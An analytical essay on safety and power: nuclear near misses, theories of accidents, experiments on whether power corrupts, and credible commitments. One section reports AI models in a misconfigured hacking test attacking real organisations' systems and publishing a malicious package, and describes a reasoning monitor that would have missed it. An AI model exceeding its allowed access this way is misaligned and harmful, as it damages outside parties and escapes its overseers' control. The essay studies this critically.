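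Perrow thought extra safety devices often made matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, which engineers had added for safety, broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow concluded that nobody should build systems of this kind if an accident would be extremely serious. That amounts to a limit on power that doesn't depend on consent or domination.

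Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick developed *high reliability theory* by studying organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. American aircraft carriers launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. Air traffic controllers guide thousands of flights a day with very few collisions. The researchers attributed this reliability to constant training, leaders who care about safety, backups and a habit of learning from near misses. For example, at least three people on a carrier control the setting of the gear that catches a landing plane, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

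These researchers didn't think the staff were unusually wise. *High reliability organizations*, a summary of their work, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's description of their view that a well-designed organisation can "compensate for well-known human frailties". Hume and Madison hoped for something similar from constitutions. The two theories make different predictions about a well-run nuclear arsenal:

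| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Several unreliable parts can make a reliable whole | Backups add complexity and can fail together |
| Decisions | Trained people on the spot can act within a clear chain of command | Complexity calls for local judgement and tight coupling for central control, and no organisation can have both |
| Learning | Staff learn from near misses and simulations | Blame, secrecy and unclear causes get in the way |
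| Expected record | Serious accidents are extremely rare | Near misses keep coming in new forms until one gets through |

### What Sagan found in the archives

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used nuclear weapons to test the two theories. In formerly classified American archives, he found a long series of close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The case should have favoured high reliability theory, because the weapons' safety record had looked excellent.

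Late on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air force centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the klaxon ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed war had begun. The command post contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop the planes.

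The fighters carried missiles for shooting down bombers and couldn't have attacked the Soviet Union, so this was still some way from an accidental nuclear war. An incident three days later was more alarming. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told the continental air defence command that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. Nothing exploded. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack. Other radars that should have checked the sighting weren't working. The office that normally warned Moorestown about passing satellites was busy with other work because of the crisis.

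The third case took place at Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a large radar to detect Soviet missiles. If commanders lost contact with the radar, they would need to know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a cable had failed. The air force therefore kept a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs circling nearby to check. On 21 January 1968 a crew member put foam cushions over a heating vent, and they caught fire. The crew bailed out, and one man died. The plane crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

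Suppose the plane had hit the radar station and one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion. Commanders would have lost the radar and the plane meant to check on it at the same moment, and sensors at the base would have signalled a nuclear blast. They expected a Soviet surprise attack to look like this, so the backup meant to prevent false alarms could have given them strong reason to believe an attack had begun.

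*Limits of safety*, a later conference summary of Sagan's research, traces such dangers to three conditions. Complex organisations add backups, such as the plane at Thule, that share hidden faults. When a system's parts are tightly coupled, a failure spreads before anyone understands it, which is how a bear in Minnesota nearly caused fighters to launch in Wisconsin. Members of an organisation also protect their own interests, which limits what it learns from accidents.

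The flights over Thule are a good example of an organisation learning poorly from an accident. In January 1966 another B-52 had collided with a refuelling plane over Palomares in Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to end the airborne patrols, but the military resisted and kept a reduced number going. The air force stopped flying them with nuclear weapons aboard only after one crashed at Thule two years later. A mistake like the one at Moorestown also happened again in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live warning system and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

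Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this history better than its rival did. He expected states newly developing nuclear forces to face even greater risks of accidents.

### Why the same record supports both theories

None of these incidents caused a nuclear explosion, and a high reliability theorist can fairly say that this was not luck. Designers had built the bombs at Thule so that a fire or crash was very unlikely to set off a nuclear explosion, and the design worked. In 1962 and 1979 officers checked an alarm against other evidence before acting on it. The officer on the runway at Volk Field improvised, which is what these theorists want well-trained people to do.

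Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that people could read Sagan's near misses as proof of either great luck or a robust system. Each near miss involves both a failure and a rescue, and the theories differ over which to count. Neither theory predicts how often accidents should happen, so Perrow's followers can explain the absence of an accident by saying that one is still coming, and high reliability theorists can explain an accident by saying that the organisation wasn't really a high reliability one.

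The near misses give only a rough idea of how reliable the safeguards are. Suppose the United States had 20 near misses in 80 years, and only one last safeguard prevented disaster each time. If that safeguard failed one time in five, the chance of surviving all 20 would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, so we can be fairly confident that it fails less often than that. The chance would be 82 percent if it failed one time in 100, and 99.8 percent if it failed one time in 10,000, so the record fits both of these failure rates well. But if near misses continued at the same pace, the chance of disaster in the next century would be about 22 percent at the higher failure rate and 0.25 percent at the lower one.

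This is much the same problem that Littlewood and Strigini found with a clean record. Near misses still provide some evidence, because investigators can ask what kept each one from becoming a catastrophe. At Thule, the design of the bombs helped prevent a nuclear explosion and should do so again in a similar crash, but the plane missed the base by seven miles only by luck. By this test, Sagan's evidence is mixed, but it still refutes the idea that the arsenals were under firm control throughout the Cold War.

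### Engineers against both camps

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues think both theories rest on loose definitions. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He put mining lower, though it has always been dangerous. Leveson and her colleagues also quote his admission that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly by how often they had accidents. If he did, his classification can't explain those accidents.

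The high reliability theorists have a similar problem. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping planes far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which hardly describes a complex system in Perrow's sense. Dulac and colleagues reasonably conclude that the safety of such simple, loosely coupled systems supports Perrow more than it refutes him.

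Roberts classed an organisation as high reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. But almost any dangerous business could pass this test, since its staff could in principle cause a disaster at any moment. Even carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. Priorities also change in wartime. In 1988, during fighting in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

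The engineers' most important point is that reliability and safety are different. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs on the way down, which produced a brief false signal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as intended, but nobody had considered how they would affect each other. For the same reason, an organisation can't make itself safe just by having everyone do their job reliably.

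Dulac and colleagues also think both camps relied too much on backups, which protect only against independent failures. An airliner leaving Miami in the 1980s lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same kind of seal off each one. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly because it trusted a second set of seals to hold if the first failed, but the cold caused both to fail. Removing a hazard or loosening the coupling between parts is usually better and cheaper than adding backups. The air force removed a hazard when it took the hydrogen bombs off its patrols, and taking vulnerable missiles off high alert would loosen the coupling.

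This is sound advice and gives a better reason for hope than the carrier studies do, but a holder has to be willing to give up some performance to follow it. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, and that must be true of many factories. A force built to launch within minutes is a harder case, because speed is one of its goals. Any sailor on a carrier can stop a landing, though not every sailor can order one. The air force, by contrast, removed Harold Hering from missile training for asking when he should refuse to launch.

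Outside pressure can also gradually weaken safety. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver counting down to a launch deadline. The agency had issued more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems in the shuttle, which had just over 4,000 components in the most critical category. NASA's leaders said that safety came first, but leaders nearly always say this, so an outsider would have learned more by asking what happened when safety threatened the schedule.

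### When AI tests reached real companies

AI developers have also had near misses recently. They test whether their models can break into computers by giving them exercises in simulations that are meant to be sealed off. They usually switch off the models' safeguards against hacking to measure what the models can do. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of such a simulation. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

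An outside partner had built the exercises. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. The models attacked real computers while trying to complete the exercises. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic published a fuller account in September. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed a batch. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The damage was nowhere near planet-scale, and Anthropic emphasised that the models had stuck to their assigned tasks and had not tried to hide what they did.

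Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. When researchers replayed the worst incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a criticism that the company also blamed the misconfiguration rather than the models' goals in a letter to Congress, and later backed away from that claim. Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

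Much of this resembles the failures Sagan described. A mistake in one contractor's settings affected companies that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case and began looking only after a rival's disclosure. Its early explanation was also the one that reflected better on its product. The backups had a hidden fault in common. One kind of monitor reads a model's written reasoning, and Anthropic found that this monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion as the model, that the targets were simulated.

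High reliability theorists could reply that Anthropic looked for problems, published embarrassing findings and corrected itself within weeks. It added new tests and monitors, and found that other monitors, which block actions as they happen, would reliably have caught the behaviour. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The company did learn, and it was more open than the nuclear establishment, which kept far worse secrets for decades. But 30 percent is still high, and Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not reveal misbehaviour this serious.

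Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests, the kind of remedy Leveson recommends, would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation isn't an option when a model has to work online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British government test in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

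### What an outside reviewer can establish

In August 2026 Anthropic made its own case that its models were safe enough. Its *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a chain of claims about *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. The report also lists weak points in its case, such as the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested more often than the company thinks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company had also disclosed that a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months.

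In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

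Limited capability is a good reason to call a system safe, but that reason disappears as the capability grows. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied partly on limited capability a year earlier. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A verdict on July's models may therefore be weak evidence about the following summer's models.

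The November assessment gave METR much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider's judgement is useful here because a company has an obvious interest in interpreting its own thresholds generously.

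The public can't fully check the finding, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone worried about a race. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, much as citizens have to trust officials who say the nuclear codes are secure.

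Even with full access, a reviewer couldn't measure everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to escape human control. Companies publish test results, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests. METR can check whether Anthropic's evidence supports its argument and whether the company left out something important. But it can't yet certify that a model has no dangerous aims, because it has no equivalent of the bank statements that an accountant can compare with a company's books.

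A harsher criticism is that METR isn't independent enough to be trusted. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The point about authority is harder to answer than the one about ties. The ties don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and it has published several that embarrass Anthropic.

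Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, according to the journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026), who also reports that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Amodei compares such arrangements to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, because the law put the supervisor there. Until a similar law covers AI, METR can warn the public about a dangerous model but can't stop the company from using it.

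Reviewers with this much access also need good security. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits for using public models. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an opening that staff had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Perrow's warning about added safety devices applies here on a small scale, because attackers might reach a powerful model through any outsider who can inspect it.

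## Whether great power changes the people who hold it

Outsiders who study how a company or government behaves today could still be wrong about the future if power changes the people in charge. In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." People use his sentence for three different claims, which call for different remedies:

- Power *changes* people, so a decent person gets worse in office. Screening candidates beforehand would then do little good, and others would have to keep watching the holder.
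- Power *reveals* people, because someone who always wanted more than their share can finally take it. In that case, careful screening could work.
- The contest for power *selects* the wrong people, because the ruthless want it more or will do more to get it. It would then help to change how people win power.

A cruel dictator's life usually fits all three claims. Experiments can at least rule out selection, because researchers can assign power at random.

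### Handing out power at random

The psychologist David Kipnis ran the classic experiment in 1972. Business students supervised workers on a simulated task. Half could use only persuasion, while the others also had powers such as changing workers' pay or firing them. Nearly all the students with these powers used them. They also thought less of their workers, took credit for the workers' output and preferred to keep their distance. But Kipnis had only 28 supervisors, according to *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), a pilot study whose results contrasted with his. Both studies are too small to show much about whether power changes people.

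Many later researchers asked people to remember or imagine being powerful. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power*, criticise this method because participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided the problem by giving people real control over money. They randomly chose 162 Swiss business students as leaders, and each anonymously decided how to split a sum with followers in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. Leaders could take 50 more for themselves, but this took 60 from the followers in total and left the group poorer. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had another option that gave them 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers.

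In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated this design with 149 leaders at another European university. Their figures below are the shares of leaders who chose a selfish option, while those from Bendahan and colleagues are estimates from a statistical model.

| Leader's power | Selfish choices, Bendahan and colleagues | Selfish choices, Giurge and colleagues |
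|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. Both results could occur without a change in character. The fourth option tripled the reward for selfishness, so it may have tempted more people. With three followers, each follower lost 20 points instead of 60 when the leader gained an extra 50, which may have seemed less unkind. Giurge and colleagues did find one sign of a real change, which was that leaders with three followers scored about seven points lower on a test of principled moral reasoning, on which the average was 39.

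Bendahan and colleagues found better evidence of change in a second experiment. Before choosing 168 leaders, they asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent endorsed the selfish option. The leaders then made fifteen decisions. After the first five, 72 of them got two more followers, and after ten they also got the more lucrative option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 19 percent of those given the extra power made no selfish choices in the last ten decisions, compared with 47 percent of those without it.

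Leaders who scored high on honesty were less selfish at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from becoming more selfish when they had more power. This effect was more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) then tested whether power also makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic, and found that it increased their sense of entitlement.

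### Power and moral character

Honesty did not protect people from the effects of power, but a strong *moral identity* may. Moral identity is how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of who they are. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) measured it, surveyed working adults, and ran an experiment in which people could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. People who had just written about an ordinary day took roughly 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about having power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

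This supports the claim that power reveals character, or at least exaggerates it. Power also seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more aware of moral questions, so it might improve some people. But a two-point difference in a game is modest, and the participants only remembered having power. A candidate for high office would also know which answers on a moral identity questionnaire would make them look good.

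Foulk describes a study of 108 managers and other leaders in ordinary workplaces. For ten working days they did short exercises, which on half the days were designed to make them feel powerful. They reported treating other people worse on those days, although more agreeable managers did so less. Since the same people behaved differently from day to day, their fixed character can't explain the whole effect, though it does seem to influence how strong it is.

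### What the combined studies found

The largest analysis combining studies of power is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey, which covers 813 samples and 269,534 people. It supports the theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less restraint. *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, explains that this happens mainly through people's feelings, and less through how they think. But boldness may make people quicker to give money away as well as to take it.

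Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, found across 132 samples that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, meaning other people's respect, was associated with less. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reached a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with theirs. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *权力接近−抑制行为理论*, a Chinese analysis of 154 articles, may explain some of the disagreement. They found that holding power directly made people more restrained, but also made them feel powerful, which made them less restrained, so experiments that create only the feeling would miss the increase in restraint.

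The most useful result for designing institutions comes from *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), where "state power" means a temporary sense of being powerful. Across 106 results from 14,871 people, feeling powerful had no clear overall effect on helping others. It increased helping by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see what participants did, and reduced it by 0.37 when nobody could, though the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

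The pattern makes sense, but the exact values of both figures may change in a recount. Only ten of the results involved visible behaviour, and four of those look like two experiments entered twice, once as unpublished work and once as an article. Some other entries have a minus sign that is missing from their margins of error.

Effects can also shrink when researchers repeat their own work. In the first three experiments of *When those who know do share*, the correlation between having power and withholding useful information fell from 0.24 to 0.14 and then to 0.09. The paper concludes that power does not undermine sharing.

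The people in these studies held far less power than it takes to harm the whole planet. Most were students who held power for minutes, and the leaders in the Swiss experiments were deciding about tens of dollars. A president gains no money by launching a missile, so a tendency to take more than one's share is weak evidence about nuclear judgement. Terrible power may even sober people, since some presidents of the nuclear age, such as Eisenhower and Kennedy, were horrified by the war plans they saw. But those presidents held office for a few years in full public view, and no experiment has given anyone lasting power over everyone else.

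### Losing the people who say no

Cotton-Barratt suggests that power corrupts mainly by insulating people from social pressure. Most of us behave tolerably well partly because we need other people, who can refuse to help us if we treat them badly. Someone who no longer needs anyone loses that reason to behave well, and may gradually stop noticing what others want.

Power also cuts its holders off from honest information. Soviet officials had more reason to report success than to tell the truth. In the late 1950s, a party chief in Ryazan promised to triple his region's meat production. He had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled later production, and he killed himself when the scheme collapsed.

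A leader who gains power can make far worse decisions without becoming less intelligent or kind, because advisers may become afraid to speak up. Suppose ten advisers each see that a plan is disastrous, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of saying so. The chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. If fear of the leader cuts each adviser's chance to 3 percent, the chance that at least one speaks up falls to about 26 percent.

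This explanation fits the finding about visible behaviour, and it suggests that a remedy is to keep powerful people dependent on others who can criticise them safely. It also gives a reason to worry more as power grows, because a president needs votes and even a dictator needs soldiers, but someone with an army of obedient machines might not depend on anyone.

### Who wins the contest

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that a few leaders with extreme personalities have caused some of history's worst disasters. They use "malevolent" to describe people who score high on traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and sadism, and their examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They fear that advanced technology could let such a person do permanent harm.

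Even a small advantage compounds over repeated contests. Suppose 1 percent of people are malevolent, and at each of four promotions they are 1.5 times as likely to succeed as anyone else. They would be 1.5^4, or about five, times as likely to reach the top, and would hold about 5 percent of the top posts. If they were twice as likely to succeed each time, they would hold about 14 percent.

Malevolent people's advantage in gaining power may not be that large or steady. Herd argues that people also gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative, because they need broad support. That is a fair point about elections, though a clever and patient malevolent person can seem trustworthy for years. It applies much less where someone can seize power suddenly.

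Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that people can't easily fake. Such tests could be valuable for choosing missile officers or an AI company's staff. They would also be useful for screening political leaders, but dangerous, because whoever ran the test could use it to disqualify opponents.

### The case that secure power improves people

Seth Herd thinks Acton's saying is wrong about the power that matters most. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* and a longer companion essay, he considers someone who controls an obedient superintelligence and has no rivals. His argument goes like this:

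1. Most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others.
2. How they behave, and eventually who they become, depends heavily on their circumstances. Danger and competition make them worse.
3. Every ruler so far has been insecure. Many risked torture or death, for themselves and their families, if they lost power.
4. Rulers also exploited people because they wanted their labour or land, and they made terrible mistakes because their advisers lied to them.
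5. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, unimaginably rich and well informed. Making everyone else prosperous would cost almost nothing.
6. Over decades or centuries, such a ruler would therefore probably become kinder and wiser.

Herd uses historical examples to argue that cruelty usually had a practical purpose. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber. Russian nobles treated their serfs worst when facing financial ruin, though Herd admits he knows about this period only from asking AI models. He also thinks bad management under dictators killed far more people than malice did.

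Herd doesn't claim that this would be safe. A truly sadistic ruler might never improve, and he puts the chance of a horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent for the people most likely to gain control, though he says his uncertainty is large.

### Would a secure ruler listen?

Herd's opponent in the debate, cousin_it, draws a different lesson from Leopold, who treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly. His character was the same in both places, but the Congolese had far less power to resist him. The early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, but that didn't protect them. Herd can answer that both cases involved greed for rubber or land, which a ruler with unlimited wealth wouldn't feel. But Leopold gave up his personal rule of the Congo in 1908 under pressure from other countries and from campaigners, and a ruler of the whole world would face no such pressure.

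Unlimited wealth wouldn't remove every motive for mistreating people. cousin_it suggests that a ruler might impose a religion or ideology, or decide to replace humanity with creatures he liked better. Another motive is status: one commenter points out that people who are already safe and rich still worry about what others think of them. Herd accepts this concern but expects that the easiest way to win admiration would be to improve people's lives.

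The experiments give Herd's argument mixed support. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and links only the former to aggression and exploitation. That fits his claim that security is good for people, but his ruler would have an extreme degree of both. The leaders in the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues were already secure in a small way, because they were anonymous, they knew exactly what their choices would do, and their followers couldn't retaliate. Many still took more when they could. Herd's best reply is that someone who owns everything doesn't want the extra twenty dollars that a student wants. The disagreement depends largely on whether people ever feel they have enough, and no experiment has tested that at anything like this scale.

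Herd's argument that an AI would advise rulers honestly is a weaker part of his case, because an obedient AI tells the truth only as long as its owner wants to hear it. cousin_it expects rulers to demand a yes-man, and cites the American government's insistence that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government. Herd answers that a ruler would have to ask for flattery deliberately and would remember doing so. But he concedes that people avoid those who raise uncomfortable questions, and that this may lead rulers to ask their AI to flatter them. Along with the fear that makes rulers cruel, security removes the danger that sometimes forces them to face facts.

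Having centuries to reflect may not help either. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 5 percent chance of starting to reflect seriously and a 1 percent chance of making some irreversible change for the worse, such as altering his own mind or silencing his critics for good. Reflection comes first only about five times in six, however long he lives. A commenter in the debate makes a similar point by imagining an all-powerful three-year-old who faces challenges only when asking for them, and whom nobody would count on to grow up well.

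### Living with a 1 to 10 percent risk

Even if Herd's estimate is right, someone has to decide whether the risk is low enough. Under Coleman's rule, a 1 percent chance of a horrible outcome is acceptable only if the harm would be less than 99 times the benefit of a good ruler. For a 10 percent chance, the limit is nine times. Someone who thinks the harm of permanent tyranny would be a million times the likely benefit should refuse, provided that refusing is safe.

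Herd doesn't think refusing is safe, since he expects that spreading such AI widely would be worse. When the possible loss is far larger than the gain, Coleman's rule means comparing the chance of disaster with the ruler and without one. Accepting a 5 percent risk then makes sense only if the alternatives carry a higher risk of something equally bad. That comparison is difficult because a war between AI owners might end in extinction, while a sadist with total control might keep people alive to suffer. Herd's figure of 1 to 10 percent also covers only the ruler's character, and leaves out the danger of the struggle for control and the chance that the AI doesn't really obey.

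Herd thinks a small group of cooperative people would be safer than one person, because their wishes would partly balance out and a sadist would be less likely to get full control. This seems right if the members come from different places and can refuse one another. If they all owe their positions to the same leader, they may fail together, as Hume warned about political parties.

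## Whether a holder can bind itself once it is stronger than everyone else

A holder that distrusts its future self, or wants others to stop distrusting it, could limit in advance what it can do later. Social scientists call a promise a *credible commitment* if other people have good reason to believe that its maker will still want to keep it, or will have to, when the time comes. Holders usually keep their promises partly because they need other people, and overwhelming power would remove that need. Anyone relying on a promise therefore has to ask whether the holder would still keep it after gaining that power.

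### How English kings learned to borrow

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes a case in which binding worked. The Stuart kings of the seventeenth century were unreliable borrowers. Charles I forced wealthy subjects to lend him money and jailed some who refused. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying bankers to whom he owed more than a million pounds. Lenders had little hope in court, because the king could dismiss judges who displeased him.

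In 1689 Parliament put William and Mary on the throne in place of James II, on terms that stopped them from raising taxes or suspending laws without its consent. A later law stopped the monarch from dismissing judges at will. People became much more willing to lend to the government, and its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14 percent on long-term loans in 1693 but only 3 percent by the 1730s. Economic historians still argue about how much of that fall was due to the constitutional changes.

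William had reasons to keep his word even if he was no more honest than the Stuarts. He needed taxes for his war with France, and Parliament, where many of the country's wealthy men sat, controlled them. It deliberately kept him short of money, granting him the customs duties for four years when earlier kings had received them for life. Parliament's side had also beheaded one king and driven out another, so William knew he could lose his throne or his life. Being bound also let him borrow far more than his predecessors, who were not.

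All of this depended on the king needing to borrow. If a king would gain £1 million by cheating his lenders, but being able to borrow again is worth £3 million to him, he'll repay them. If he then found a silver mine that could pay for all his wars, future loans would be worth nothing to him, and he would gain by defaulting. If he could also use the silver to buy an army that could defeat Parliament, nobody could remove him for it. A holder with a decisive strategic advantage would be in a similar position, because it would no longer need others' cooperation and they couldn't remove it for breaking its promises.

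### Making a promise expensive to break

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince rival states, before AI makes it stronger than all of them, that it would not use its power to threaten their existence. Patell and Guest call that use of power "trampling". Rivals that feared it might start a war to stop the United States from gaining the advantage, even at the risk of nuclear escalation, so the United States would benefit from making a promise they believed.

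One way to convince them is to accept a cost. There are four kinds, which differ in when the holder pays and whether its later conduct affects the bill:

| Kind of cost | When the holder pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A president publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty and would lose face by going back on it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A country mobilises its troops in a crisis |
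| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A country keeps paying to run a nuclear base on an ally's soil |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its promise | A country deposits assets with a third party, which returns them only if it behaves |

Scholars first used this theory to explain how countries show they are willing to fight, as with the troops and the base. Showing restraint is harder. In the model in the paper's appendix, a holder is either restrained or aggressive, and it sends a signal that costs *m*. A rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side *c*. If the rival waits, the holder gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it. Dominance is worth *V* to an aggressive holder and nothing extra to a restrained one.

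- If the holder has tied its hands, an aggressive one gets *V* − *m* by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*.
- If the cost is sunk, an aggressive holder gets *V* − *m* by breaking its promise and −*m* by keeping it. The *m* is the same on both sides, so it makes no difference, and the holder breaks the promise however much it paid. Instalments fail for the same reason.

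Others can't infer the holder's intentions from a sunk cost either. An aggressive holder gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a war before its advantage arrives, so it will willingly accept the same loss and wait.

An aggressive holder would also copy a binding vow, so rivals can't tell from the vow which type of holder they face. But if *m* is large enough, they don't need to know, because both types will hold back. Hume had the same aim when he advised designing constitutions for knaves.

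It is hard to make *m* large enough, because a cost that matters today may be trivial to a holder with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. Forfeiting a trillion dollars would cost the United States about 3 percent of a year's output now, but only 0.3 percent if AI had multiplied its output by ten. A bad reputation might also matter less. Other states punish a liar by refusing to cooperate in future, which wouldn't much trouble a country that could overrule them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if they benefited. Patell and Guest think some cost would remain, since being rich and admired may be more attractive than ruling the world as a tyrant, but that it probably wouldn't be enough on its own to make a promise credible.

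The *type shift problem* is that a holder's intentions may change. Elections bring in new officials, and those already in office may want more power once they can have it, as some of the experiments on power suggest. If each new president has a 90 percent chance of keeping a predecessor's promise, the chance that five in a row will keep it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. England's settlement handled this problem well because Parliament was still there to restrain William's successors, but the settlement was never tested on a king who no longer needed Parliament's money.

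### Taking the option away

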